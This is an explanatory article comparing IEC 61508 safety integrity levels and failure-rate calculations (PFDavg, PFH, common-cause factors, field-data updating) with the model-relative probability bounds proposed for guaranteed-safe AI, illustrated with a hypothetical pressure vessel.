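# Probability bounds in guaranteed-safe AI compared with failure-rate targets in functional safety

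## Two ways of putting a number on safety

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that covers equipment that must act to prevent harm, such as the circuit that stops a saw when someone opens its guard, or the valve that vents a reactor when the pressure rises. Its main international standard, IEC 61508, dates from the late 1990s, and process plants, railways, machine builders and car makers use versions of it. Engineers who follow the standard set a numerical limit on how often each protective action may fail.

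Guaranteed-safe AI, a family of proposals named in 2024, is much newer than functional safety. Its proponents want a proved upper limit on the probability that an AI system causes harm. This limit and the failure-rate targets in functional safety are both small numbers about rare, bad events, but whether they can be compared directly depends on what each one measures.

### Safety functions and demands

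In its basic guide to the standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or damage to health. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. The guide gives the example of an electric motor that might overheat. A thermal sensor in the windings that cuts the power before the motor overheats provides functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not respond to an input.

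The protective action is a safety function, which IEC 61508 defines as a function intended "to achieve or maintain a safe state" of the "equipment under control" (the machine or plant that could do the damage) in respect of a specific hazardous event. Venting a pressure vessel fits this definition because it puts the vessel in a safe state. Ladkin (2008), who quotes the definition in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, thinks it is too narrow. An airbag reduces harm but doesn't return the car to a safe state, because the car is wrecked whether or not the airbag works. He proposes to treat the airbag as an honorary safety function.

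A demand is an occasion when the safety function is needed. Demands often come from the ordinary control system that runs the plant. *Concepts and Requirements*, a summary of a chapter in Marvin Rausand's textbook on safety-critical systems, describes the usual arrangement where demands are rare: the control system keeps the plant in a safe state, and the plant needs the safety function only when control fails. The safety function is therefore idle most of the time and can break without anyone noticing. A fault that disables it and stays hidden until a test or a demand reveals it is called a dangerous undetected failure. Technicians therefore run proof tests, checking at regular intervals that the function still works.

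### The two halves of a specification

Before anyone designs a safety function, engineers set out its requirements in a safety requirements specification. This contains functional requirements, which state, in IEC's words, "what the function does", and integrity requirements, which state how likely the function must be to perform satisfactorily when needed.

The IEC's worked example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover that an operator lifts to clean the blade. Slightly simplified, the two sentences for that machine are as follows.

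- Functional: when the operator lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the interlock shall cut power to the motor and apply the brake, so that the blade stops within one second.
- Integrity: this function shall meet safety integrity level 2.

The first sentence comes from a hazard analysis, which determines how far the cover can open before the blade becomes a danger and how fast the blade has to stop. The second comes from a risk assessment, which considers how bad the injury would be (IEC's range runs from a bruise to the loss of a hand) and how often people lift the cover, which could be many times a day or less than once a month. A brake that always takes three seconds to stop the blade fails the functional requirement, however dependable it is. A brake that engages on only nine attempts out of ten is far too unreliable, even though it stops the blade fast enough, in half a second, when it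 does engage.

Real specifications are longer than two sentences. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, reproduces the list from IEC 61511, the version of the standard for process plants. Its more than two dozen entries include the safe state, the response time, the interval between proof tests, the integrity level, and the assumed sources and rate of demands. She also stresses that an integrity level applies to a single safety function, never to a whole safety system.

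### The four integrity levels

A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four bands, with level 4 the strictest. Each band has a range of permitted failure figures, which the standard expresses in one of two ways depending on how often demands occur.

PFDavg, the average probability of dangerous failure on demand, is the mean share of time for which the safety function is unavailable. Engineers use it when demands come about once a year or less. PFH is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour, and they use it when demands come more often than that or when the function works continuously. (The P is a leftover from an earlier edition, which spoke of a probability per hour.)

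| SIL | PFDavg, for rare demands | PFH, for frequent or continuous demands |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | 1e-9 to below 1e-8 per hour |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | 1e-8 to below 1e-7 per hour |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | 1e-7 to below 1e-6 per hour |
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | 1e-6 to below 1e-5 per hour |

The two measures suit different rates of demand. When demands are rare, a broken safety function may do no harm for months, and technicians have a fair chance of finding the fault before the function is needed. The useful measure is therefore the fraction of time the function is out of action. When demands are frequent, the next one will probably arrive before anybody can make the plant safe. Almost every dangerous failure then leads to a hazardous event, so the useful measure is how often dangerous failures occur.

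Lundteigen reads the middle column as a limit on how often a function may fail per demand. A function with a PFDavg of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band, may fail no more than once in 200 demands. If the plant produces one demand a year, a hazardous event gets past the function about once in 200 years.

*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains that the lower bound of the SIL 4 band, one failure in 100,000 demands, is a limit on claims. Nobody may claim a better figure under the standard, however good the equipment, but the function is not required to fail that often. The paper also questions the word "frequency" for the strictest figures in the right-hand column. A rate of 1e-8 per hour means one failure in a hundred million hours, or more than 11,000 years, which is far longer than the systems in question generally run.

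A SIL also sets rules for hardware redundancy, software development, working procedures and tools, and these rules become stricter from SIL 1 to SIL 4. They are needed because, according to Lundteigen, PFDavg and PFH leave out some kinds of failure and rest on uncertain data and assumptions. An engineer who has calculated a PFDavg of 0.005 has therefore met only one of the conditions for SIL 2.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

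The AI proposals respond to the limits of testing. Developers of large AI models test them before release by running trials and hiring people to provoke bad behaviour. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that such trials can find faults but cannot show that none exist. They give the example of ChatGPT, which evaluators examined over several months but whose safeguards users got round within a day of its release. For systems that could do serious damage, they want a positive, quantitative guarantee, and they propose building it from three components.

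The first component is a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The second is a safety specification, a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The third is a verifier, which produces evidence that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model, in a form that others can check. The strongest evidence is a proof that the system never violates the specification. A weaker result is a proved upper limit on the probability of a violation, which can be compared with a failure-rate target.

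A verifier needs a world model to connect a system's outputs to harm. Without one, as Dalrymple and colleagues explain, it can only establish facts about inputs and outputs, such as which command the controller sends to a valve after a given sensor reading. Whether that command hurts anyone depends on what the valve, the vessel and the people nearby do next, which the world model has to describe. For a self-driving car, their world model would cover the other road users, the layout of the road, the weather and the rest of the vehicle.

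However, the result holds "relative to the world model". The guarantee is that if the surroundings behave as the model describes, the probability of a violation is at most a given value. The verifier proves this conditional statement, but not that the surroundings behave as the model describes. Similarly, we can prove that the angles of a triangle on a flat surface add up to 180 degrees, but we have to measure a field to find out whether it is flat. An upper limit that depends on a model in this way is a model-relative bound. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the model's assumptions may hold only part of the time, and they ask that people be able to audit the model or monitor it while the system runs.

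### A comparison the proposals make themselves

Dalrymple and colleagues make the comparison with functional safety themselves. They begin by noting that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices undergo exceptionally rigorous certification, and argue that AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical and should then meet standards at least as strict. They want developers to supply quantitative assessments so that society can set a clear level of safety, such as a permitted yearly frequency of adverse events of a given size.

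A footnote in the same paper goes further, describing AI Safety Levels as a type of safety integrity level (SIL) framework and naming IEC 61508 as one of the standards built on such frameworks. The AI company Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels in 2023 to grade models by how dangerous their capabilities are. The likeness is loose, because an AI Safety Level grades the source of the danger, while a SIL grades the protection against it. A plant can contain a very dangerous vessel with only a SIL 1 function on it if other safeguards provide most of the protection. Still, the footnote shows that the paper was written with functional safety in mind.

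The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) publicly likened the guarantees it intends for AI to the standards of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reported the comparison that April. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the page for its £59 million programme, promised quantitative guarantees "in the way we have come to expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation". Dalrymple, the programme's first director, used nearly the same words in November 2024, in a statement that ARIA (2024) published.

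ARIA revised its *Safeguarded AI* programme in May 2026 to concentrate on software tools for verification and on cybersecurity, and it cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical processes. It explained that AI capabilities had advanced faster than it had projected. The programme's page now gives its goal as "quantitative guarantees of correctness and fail-safety" for code, control systems and models that AI produces, and the goal mentions neither industry. The focus on cybersecurity also moves the programme away from IEC 61508, since IEC's 2004 guide puts protection against unauthorised interference outside the standard's scope.

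Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, still contains the older ambition, though less prominently. It describes guarantees that hold relative to a formal model, gives an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome as an example of a specification, and lists industrial process control among the fields where the tools might one day apply. Functional safety is already well established in process control, and Ladkin reports that some engineers even worry that the process industries had too much influence on IEC 61508.

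### A vessel with a trip and a learned controller

A hypothetical plant shows how both numbers apply to the same equipment. The plant makes 1,000 batches of a chemical a year in a pressure vessel. A learned controller, which is software trained to do its task rather than given hand-written rules, runs each batch and is meant to keep the pressure near a set point. In the model of the vessel, pressure rises and falls in units called steps.

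A trip, a separate device with its own sensor, logic and valve, sits beside the controller. When the pressure reaches five steps above the set point, the trip opens a relief path and the vessel vents. In the standard's terms, the vessel is the equipment under control, the learned controller is its control system, and the trip performs the safety function. Each rise to that pressure is a demand on the trip.

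The functional half of the trip's specification requires the trip to open the relief path when the pressure reaches five steps above the set point. A real specification would add a time limit, and Lundteigen's sample entry for a high-pressure trip allows 500 milliseconds. For the integrity half, suppose the risk assessment calls for SIL 2. The trip has dangerous undetected failures at a rate of 1e-6 per hour, or about one in 114 years of service, and technicians test it once a year. Averaging the chance of a hidden fault over the year between tests gives a PFDavg of about 0.004, which is within the SIL 2 band.

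The controller's developers have written a world model of the vessel and a safety specification, which requires the pressure to stay less than five steps above the set point throughout a batch. Their verifier has proved that the probability of a violation in any one batch is no greater than a stated figure, provided the vessel behaves as the model describes.

The two numbers are connected because how often the controller lets a batch reach the trip point determines which column of targets applies. The PFDavg column applies only while demands stay at about one a year or fewer. At 1,000 batches a year, that means no more than about one batch in a thousand may reach the trip point. If the controller does worse than that, the engineers must use the PFH column.

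So the engineer who fills in the specification has two small numbers. The one for the trip comes from a failure rate and a test interval. The one for the controller comes from a proof, and the developers of this second kind of number have compared it with the safety of nuclear plants and airliners. Which of the two, if either, belongs in the integrity half of the specification?

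## How a PFDavg or PFH figure is calculated

The vessel's trip has a PFDavg of about 0.004. An engineer can calculate this by hand from one failure rate and one test interval if several assumptions hold.

The standard defines PFDavg as a "mean unavailability" (quoted in Ladkin's *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*). This is the probability that the equipment is unable to do its job at a given moment, averaged over time.

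The calculation of a "probability of failure on demand" does not include the demand. A trip that is broken from March to June is unavailable for those months whether or not the pressure ever rises. *Concepts and Requirements* points out that the name is a little misleading, because it sounds like a conditional probability, calculated given that a demand has arrived.

### The saw-tooth curve

Just after a proof test, the technicians know that the trip works, so the probability of a hidden fault is zero. The probability then climbs steadily until the next test, when they find and repair any fault, and it drops back to zero. Plotted over several years, it forms a sawtooth.

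PFDavg is the average height of the teeth. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, derives it as follows. Suppose that dangerous undetected failures occur at a constant rate λ, and that the time between tests is T. The probability that the trip has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt). When λt is well below 0.1, this is very nearly λt, which is a straight line. The average of a straight line that rises from 0 to λT is half its final height:

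PFDavg = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT / 2

A fault is about equally likely to start at any point between two tests, so it stays hidden for half the interval on average.

For the trip, λ is 1e-6 per hour and T is one year, or 8,760 hours, so λT is 0.00876. PFDavg is about half that, 0.00438 (the exact exponential gives 0.00437), which is inside the SIL 2 band of 0.001 to 0.01. The trip is therefore out of action for an average of 38 hours per year. In nearly every year it works throughout, but about once in 114 years it breaks and stays broken for about six months.

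The test interval matters as much as the failure rate. The same trip has a PFDavg of 0.00037 (SIL 3) if it is tested every month, but 0.022 (SIL 1) if it is tested every five years.

The average also doesn't show how high the probability of a hidden fault rises between tests. If technicians test the trip every two years, PFDavg is 0.0088, which is still in the SIL 2 band, but the probability of a hidden fault is above the band's upper limit of 0.01 for the last 43% of each interval. The IEC standard *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) suggests two remedies for long intervals. A company can cap the probability just before a test, or require it to stay below the band's upper limit for, say, 90% of the time.

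The formula omits two smaller contributions. The first comes from dangerous failures that the equipment detects at once by monitoring itself. Lundteigen takes a sensor with the same rate of hidden failures as the trip, adds detected failures at three times that rate, and allows eight hours for each repair. The detected failures raise PFDavg from 0.00438 to 0.00441. Engineers therefore usually ignore them, except for equipment such as subsea valves, where a repair can take months. The second contribution comes from failures that the demand itself causes. The standard counts these too, using a probability per demand instead of a rate per hour.

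### Adding a second channel

Suppose the plant installs a second complete trip, identical to the first, so that either one can vent the vessel. Engineers call each of them a channel. If the two fail independently, the probability that both have failed by time t is (λt)², and the average over the interval is (λT)²/3, or 0.000026. That is 170 times better than one channel and falls in the SIL 4 band. (Simply squaring 0.00438 would give too low a figure, because both channels are most likely to be faulty at the same time, late in the interval.)

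But identical channels don't fail independently. Lundteigen gives the example of two shutdown valves that both fail to close because they have the same undersized actuator. Heat, damp, a bad batch of parts or a technician who makes the same mistake twice can also disable both. These are common cause failures, and the usual way to include them is to assume that a fixed share of each channel's failures, β, disables every channel at once. The rest are independent. PFDavg for two channels is then

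PFDavg = ((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2

With β at 10%, the independent part is 0.00002 and the common cause part is 0.00044, for a total of 0.00046. The second channel makes the trip about ten times less likely to fail on demand, compared with 170 times if the channels failed independently.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | PFDavg of the two-channel trip | Part of PFDavg due to common causes |
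|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000026 | none |
| 1% | 0.000069 | 64% |
| 2% | 0.00011 | 78% |
| 5% | 0.00024 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.00046 | 95% |

Even at a β of 1%, common causes account for most of the result. Adding channels beyond the second hardly helps. At a β of 5%, Lundteigen finds a PFDavg of 0.00024 for two channels and 0.00022 for either three or four. If all failures were independent, the four-channel figure would be about one in a billion.

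So the figure for any redundant system depends mainly on β, which is hard to measure because common cause failures are rare. Typical values range from 1% to 10% and come largely from expert judgement. One way to estimate β is a checklist in IEC 62061, a related standard for machinery. Designers score points for measures such as separate cable routes, different technologies in the two channels and staff who understand common causes, and the total gives a β of 10%, 5%, 2% or 1%. In Lundteigen's worked example, the score is 77 out of 100, which gives a β of 2%.

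The result also depends on which common cause model is used. The simple β model assumes that a common cause disables every channel, which is pessimistic for three or more channels. The PDS method, published by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, multiplies β by 0.3 for four channels when any one of them is sufficient. At a β of 5%, this lowers the four-channel trip's PFDavg from 0.00022 to 0.00007, which moves it from the SIL 3 band to the SIL 4 band with no change to the equipment. According to IEC, the third edition of IEC 61508 will add requirements on common cause failures. Voting on that edition is due to close in November 2026.

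### PFH

PFH, the measure for more frequent demands, is the expected number of dangerous failures in a period, divided by the length of the period in hours. For a single channel this is the rate of dangerous failures, so the trip has a PFH of 1e-6 per hour. The test interval doesn't affect the result, because with frequent demands the next demand will probably expose a fault before a technician does. For the same reason, engineers can leave detected failures out of the calculation only if the equipment puts the plant in a safe state as soon as it detects one.

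A PFH of 1e-6 is the lowest value in the SIL 1 band. The same trip with the same annual test therefore has a SIL 2 figure if demands come once a year or less, and a SIL 1 figure if they come more often.

This is partly because PFH is a conservative measure near the boundary. Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that PFH is an upper limit on the frequency of hazardous events, which may be lower because technicians find some faults before a demand occurs. With one demand a year, the PFDavg calculation gives the vessel 0.0044 hazardous events a year, while PFH includes all 0.0088 failures a year.

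The two columns of the SIL table roughly agree at that boundary. A function with a PFDavg of 0.01 and one demand a year allows 0.01 hazardous events a year, or about 1.1e-6 per hour, which is close to the 1e-6 at which the PFH column changes from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

With two channels and a β of 10%, the trip's PFH is 1.07e-7 per hour, which is in the SIL 2 band. Common causes contribute 1e-7 of that rate.

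Engineers also have to know whether a figure is a PFDavg or a PFH. *SIL methodology*, a guide from the equipment maker ABB, describes a controller with a certified figure of 2.25e-5. That is in the SIL 4 band if it is a PFDavg, but if it is a PFH it is too high even for SIL 1, which requires less than 1e-5 per hour.

### Setting the target

The calculation so far gives the figure that a trip achieves. The figure that it needs comes from the risk. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, a help page that reproduces an explanation by IEC, gives the relation for rare demands:

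hazard rate = demand rate × PFDavg

Engineers calculate the target PFDavg by dividing the tolerable hazard rate by the expected demand rate.

Suppose the company that owns the vessel will tolerate one failure to vent in 200 years, or 0.005 a year, and the controller causes one demand a year. The target PFDavg is then 0.005, which falls in SIL 2. The trip's PFDavg of 0.0044 meets this target and gives one failure to vent in about 228 years. If the controller caused a demand only once in ten years, the target would be 0.05 and SIL 1 would be enough. A controller that causes fewer demands therefore lowers the requirement on the trip. To prevent unreasonable claims, IEC limits how reliable engineers may assume a control system to be.

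For frequent or continuous demands, engineers treat PFH as the hazard rate and require it to be no higher than the tolerable rate.

People set the tolerable rate rather than calculating it from the equipment. IEC lists the law, regulators' guidelines, industry standards, expert advice and negotiation between the parties as inputs, and gives weight to the views of the people exposed to the hazard. Those people usually face other hazards too, so a company may decide how much total risk to permit for the most exposed worker and allot a share to each safety function.

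The multiplication is valid only if demands on the trip and faults in it are independent, which is why the trip has its own sensor. If it shared the controller's sensor, a pressure reading that was too low could make the controller overfill the vessel and also stop the trip from opening. The demand and the fault would then occur together, and the hazard rate could be far higher than the product.

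The length of a demand also matters. *Concepts and Requirements* gives the example of a fire pump that fails to start on 2% of fires. A fire takes three hours to put out, and the pump has a 1% chance per hour of failing while it runs, which adds another 3%. With one fire every 20 years, the pump fails to put one out about once in 400 years. A calculation using only the PFDavg of 2% would give once in 1,000 years.

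### Failures without a rate

Everything above concerns random hardware failures, which result from physical degradation such as corrosion or fatigue. The standard treats all other failures as systematic. A systematic failure comes from a fault present from the start, recurs whenever the same conditions recur, and stops only when somebody changes the design, the procedure or the documents. Lundteigen gives the example of a smoke detector in the wrong place, which may never detect smoke even if it is in perfect working order.

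Suppose the specification sets the trip to open at five steps above the set point, but the vessel can withstand only four. The trip will pass every proof test, because technicians test it against the specification, but it will open too late on every demand. The λ in the formula does not account for this error. A second trip built to the same specification would not help. IEC makes the same point about software, where identical channels help little because they contain the same errors.

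IEC accepts that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". Under the standard, a company may still claim that a function achieves its target figure if it has met all the other requirements, including those on how people specify, write, review and test the software. So when a supplier claims SIL 2 for the trip's software, the evidence is mostly about how its staff worked, and the supplier does not have to estimate how often the software fails. The calculation methods in Part 6 of the standard are for hardware failures only.

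In practice, random and systematic failures are less clearly separated. Lundteigen expects systematic faults to cause most of the failures in plants. Technicians often repair a fault without finding its cause, so it recurs at irregular intervals and enters the failure statistics along with the random ones. The failure rate used in the formula may therefore include some systematic failures, depending on who supplied it.

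### Requirements besides the figure

The hardware rules that come with a SIL are called architectural constraints. They set the highest SIL that the sensors, the logic and the valves may each support, regardless of the calculated PFDavg.

The limit depends on how many faults the subsystem can tolerate, whether the device is simple or complex, and the subsystem's safe failure fraction, which is the share of all its failures that are either safe or detected immediately. A device counts as complex unless engineers know all the ways it can fail, know exactly how it behaves when it does, and have enough dependable data to support the claimed failure rates. *Concepts and Requirements* gives the limits, some of which appear below.

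| Safe failure fraction | One simple device | One complex device | Two complex devices, either sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | SIL 1 | not permitted | SIL 1 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 2 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |

If the vessel's trip uses a "smart" sensor, with its own software, the sensor will probably count as complex. With a safe failure fraction of 85%, a single sensor of this type supports only SIL 1. The plant would have to add a second sensor to claim SIL 2, even though the PFDavg of 0.0044 was already low enough.

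The safe failure fraction is an odd measure because more safe failures raise a device's score, even when its dangerous failures are just as frequent. Lundteigen and Rausand note that engineers have debated whether it is suitable. Only companies with extensive field data can use the standard's other route, which does not require the safe failure fraction.

The last requirement is systematic capability, a rating of how far the development process justifies confidence that a device is free of systematic faults at a given SIL. ABB stresses that a function reaches its SIL only when it meets all three of the failure figure, the architectural constraints and the systematic capability. According to IEC, the third edition will clarify the difference between the SIL a function requires and the capability a device has achieved.

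### Software and the meaning of the figure

Ladkin thinks statistics can be used to judge software, even though the standard classes every software failure as systematic. A program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time, but the inputs may arrive at random. Suppose the trip's software fails whenever the pressure jumps by more than three steps between two readings, and these jumps occur at random. The failures then occur at random too, and engineers can estimate how often.

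For rare demands, he models the software as a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with the same chance of failure each time. He writes the chance of failure per demand as pfd, and argues that it is a different quantity from PFDavg, despite the similar name. If the software gives the wrong answer to one demand in 1,000 and restarts well before the next demand, its pfd is 0.001. But it is running whenever a demand comes, so the share of time for which it is unavailable is zero, and so is its PFDavg. If the restart takes long enough to matter, the unavailability also depends on when the demands arrive. Because pfd contains no information about that timing, there is no general way to convert one number into the other.

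This relies on a strict reading of "unavailable". One could reply that faulty software is not in a state to perform as required on the inputs that trigger the fault. The standard's notes also count failures caused by the demand towards PFDavg, and those have a probability per demand. Still, Ladkin is right that the usual formula does not fit software. A program doesn't decay between tests, so λT/2 has no meaning for it, and testing it twice as often would not halve its probability of failure on demand.

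This difficulty does not arise in continuous operation. If software failures follow a Poisson process, arriving independently at a constant average rate, PFH is that rate. Ladkin still doubts that "frequency" is the right word, since he reserves it for events that actually happen. "Probability" and "likelihood" avoid this problem, but he leaves open what they would mean.

### The assumptions behind the figure

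PFDavg is therefore the output of a model, just as the bound on the vessel's controller is. The trip is unavailable 0.44% of the time if the following assumptions hold.

- **The failure rate is constant.** Lundteigen considers this reasonable for electronics, but valves and other mechanical parts wear out. Engineers deal with wear by treating the rate as constant for a limited period and then recalculating it.
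- **Every test finds every hidden fault, and every repair leaves the trip as good as new.** Real tests miss some faults. Technicians can test shutdown valves one at a time, for example, but they may be unable to shut down the whole plant to see whether the shared hydraulic supply can close them all at once. If the annual test finds 90% of the trip's faults, and the rest stay hidden until the plant replaces the trip after 20 years, PFDavg rises to 0.013 and the trip drops to the SIL 1 band. The PDS method, as Lundteigen (2007), in *PDS method*, describes it, adds a separate term for failures that tests cannot reveal.
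- **Channels fail independently, apart from the share β.** This matters only if there is more than one channel, but it then largely determines the answer.
- **The specification is correct.** A trip that opens at the wrong pressure has the same PFDavg as one that opens at the right pressure.

The failure rate is an estimate that engineers take from manufacturers' analyses, handbooks or records of equipment in service. If the trip's true rate is 3e-6 per hour instead of 1e-6, its PFDavg is 0.013, which is too high for the SIL 2 band. The plant's operators can discover such an error by counting the faults found in tests.

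## How failure-rate targets are checked against experience

The trip's calculated PFDavg can be no more trustworthy than the evidence for its failure rate of 1e-6 per hour, and the sources of that evidence often disagree.

### Where the rates come from

Oil and gas companies pool their failure records through OREDA (Offshore Reliability Data), which publishes handbooks of failure rates by equipment type. SINTEF publishes another collection, the PDS data handbook. Its 2021 edition, *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), draws mainly on records from 54 facilities, most of them offshore in Norway, run by seven operators. Excluding subsea and well equipment, the records cover more than 3 billion hours of service.

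Such records need interpretation. A valve that closes slowly has failed dangerously only if it takes longer than its specification allows, and a technician's note may not show whether it did. Equipment experts and plant staff therefore classified some 30,000 maintenance notes and work orders by hand.

A new device has no service history, so its supplier usually offers an analysis instead. Engineers list the ways in which each part can fail, estimate how often each failure occurs, and work out whether the device's self-monitoring would detect it. Ottermo and colleagues had little operating data on control logic, the part of a trip that contains most of the software, so they used suppliers' figures and expert judgement.

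Pooled records and suppliers' analyses also include different failures. According to exida, a company that produces such analyses, OREDA includes failures caused by site procedures, such as maintenance errors and exceptional stress, as well as failures caused by the product itself. OREDA's supporters argue that a realistic PFDavg has to include all of them. A supplier working from drawings can hardly know how a particular plant will treat the device.

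Laboratory cycle tests, in which a machine opens and closes a valve over and over, can also produce failure rates that are too low. exida's *getting realistic failure rate data part 5* describes rates for one set of solenoid valves that are about ten times too low for this reason. A valve that moves constantly has no chance to stick, but a safety trip valve may sit still for a year before it is needed.

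### How far the rates disagree

The handbook's entry for shutdown valves, which covers 1,846 valves at ten facilities, shows how much failure rates vary even within one careful collection. The table shows some of these rates and the PFDavg each would give for a single valve tested once a year.

| Shutdown valves | Hidden dangerous failures per million hours | PFDavg with a yearly test | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
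| All ten facilities | 2.3 | 0.0101 | SIL 1 |
| Facility with the lowest rate | 1.1 | 0.0048 | SIL 2 |
| Facility with the highest rate | 6.9 | 0.030 | SIL 1 |
| Valves of up to 1 inch | 1.3 | 0.0057 | SIL 2 |
| Valves of more than 18 inches | 7.0 | 0.031 | SIL 1 |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference in failure rates between the facilities. The lowest rate comes from 21 failures in 20 million hours, which gives a 90% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 1.5 failures per million hours. The highest comes from 8 failures in 1.2 million hours. Its interval is wider, at about 3.3 to 12, but is well above the first.

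The 90% interval for the pooled rate is much narrower, at 2.1 to 2.6. It describes the average over all ten facilities, and the facilities with the highest and lowest rates both lie outside it. An engineer who reads it as the likely range for a new plant will be far too confident.

The pooled rate also depends on how failures are weighted. Two facilities had far more failures than the others, typically because one systematic cause kept recurring or because the classification was doubtful. Ottermo and colleagues gave these failures a quarter of their normal weight, which lowered the rate from about 2.7 to 2.3. This is defensible for predicting random failures elsewhere, but it discounts failures that did occur.

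The rate assumed for the trip is optimistic by these figures, because it is meant to cover the sensor, the logic and the valve together but is less than half the pooled rate for a shutdown valve alone.

### What the standards require of the data

Clause 11.9.3 of the process-industry standard, IEC 61511-1 (second edition), requires reliability data to be "credible, traceable, documented and justified" and based on field feedback from similar devices in a similar operating environment. Ottermo and colleagues explain that if the failure rate assumed at the design stage is too low, the plant will get less risk reduction than predicted.

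According to *Procedures for updating test intervals based on experience data* (Vatn, 2024), Part 2 of IEC 61508 also recommends using a conservative failure rate, one that has a 70% probability of being higher than the true rate. If the engineers' best estimate for the trip is 1e-6 per hour, with a standard deviation of the same size, which is roughly typical of OREDA's data, the 70% value is about 1.2e-6 per hour. PFDavg then rises from 0.0044 to 0.0053, which is still in the SIL 2 band but no longer meets the company's target of 0.005.

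According to *Concepts and Requirements*, companies that use extensive field data to avoid the safe failure fraction must calculate confidence levels for the failure rates, not just single values.

A record of successful service can also replace some of the evidence about how a device was developed. IEC 61508 calls this "proven in use" and IEC 61511 calls it "prior use". The argument depends on the old service resembling the new. For example, ten good years in clean gas are little evidence of how a pressure sensor will behave in a corrosive slurry.

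According to IEC, the third edition of IEC 61508 will have a revised annex on proven in use in Part 7, with new wording, explanations and examples. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, so the 2010 edition still applies. Part 1 will also clarify how the standard treats AI, although IEC limits the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and otherwise refers readers to outside guidance.

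The obligations continue after the plant starts up. Hauge and Lundteigen (2008) describe them under the two standards in *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase*. Staff collect data to verify that each safety function meets its functional and integrity requirements, check that the design assumptions still hold, and act when performance falls short. If they have to change the hardware or software, the standards require them to return to the relevant design phase, and sometimes to the hazard analysis.

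### Fifty trips and three failures

Suppose the company owns fifty vessels like the one in the example, each with the same trip and the same yearly test. Together, the trips accumulate 438,000 hours of service a year. If the assumed rate is right, technicians should find an average of 0.44 hidden failures a year. They would find none in 65% of years, one in 28%, two in 6%, and three or more in 1%.

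Hauge and Lundteigen recommend comparing the number of failures in each group of similar devices with a target, which is the number expected from the design rate. For 500 smoke detectors with a rate of 1e-6 per hour, the target is about four a year. Four failures would be acceptable, but the plant should still consider removing the causes. If the plant finds more, it should analyse them and consider testing more often, because the design rate may have been too optimistic and the function may no longer meet its SIL.

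Some Norwegian companies had been dividing the number of failures by the number of tests and comparing the result with a fixed limit. But a detector tested every two years has about twice as long to develop a hidden fault as one tested every year, so the same fraction can correspond to quite different failure rates. Counting failures over a period of service avoids this problem, provided that every device is tested at least once in the period.

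Now suppose the technicians find three failed trips in the first year. Dividing three by 438,000 hours gives a rate of 6.8e-6 per hour, nearly seven times the assumed value. At that rate the PFDavg is 0.03, well into the SIL 1 band.

A single bad year could still be partly bad luck, so Hauge and Lundteigen do not accept the new rate on its own until there is enough experience behind it. Their rule of thumb is that the hours of service multiplied by the number of failures should exceed 3 million. Here the product is 1.3 million, so the engineers combine the new data with the design rate:

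updated rate = (γ + x) / (α + t)

In this formula, x is the number of failures found and t is the total hours of service. The other two terms represent the evidence behind the design rate, treated as γ failures already observed in α hours. With the guideline's default uncertainty, the trip's design rate counts as one failure in a million hours. The updated rate is (1 + 3) / (1,000,000 + 438,000), or 2.8e-6 per hour, and PFDavg is 0.012, so the trip is no longer in the SIL 2 band.

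The guideline also requires a plant to halve the test interval if the failure rate from operating experience is more than twice the design rate and the whole 90% confidence interval lies above the design rate. Three failures in 438,000 hours give a confidence interval of 1.9e-6 to 1.8e-5 per hour. Both conditions hold, so the plant must test the trips every six months.

Testing every six months may not be enough. With the updated rate, it reduces PFDavg to 0.0061, which is in the SIL 2 band but still above the company's target of 0.005. If the true rate is 6.8e-6, as estimated from the year's data, PFDavg would still be 0.015 and the trip would remain in SIL 1.

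Testing more often may also be the wrong remedy. Hauge and Lundteigen warn that similar devices can fail for the same identifiable reason, such as a repeated calibration error or sand in the valves. More frequent tests would then keep finding the same fault, and the plant's operators need to find and remove its cause.

The same procedure can justify testing less often. In one of the guideline's examples, 800 smoke detectors should have had about 11 hidden failures in two years but had only two. The 90% interval for the failure rate lies entirely below the design rate, so the plant can consider doubling the time between tests. The staff must first check whether they recorded and classified every failure correctly and whether their tests can reveal every type of hidden fault, because a poor test also produces a low count.

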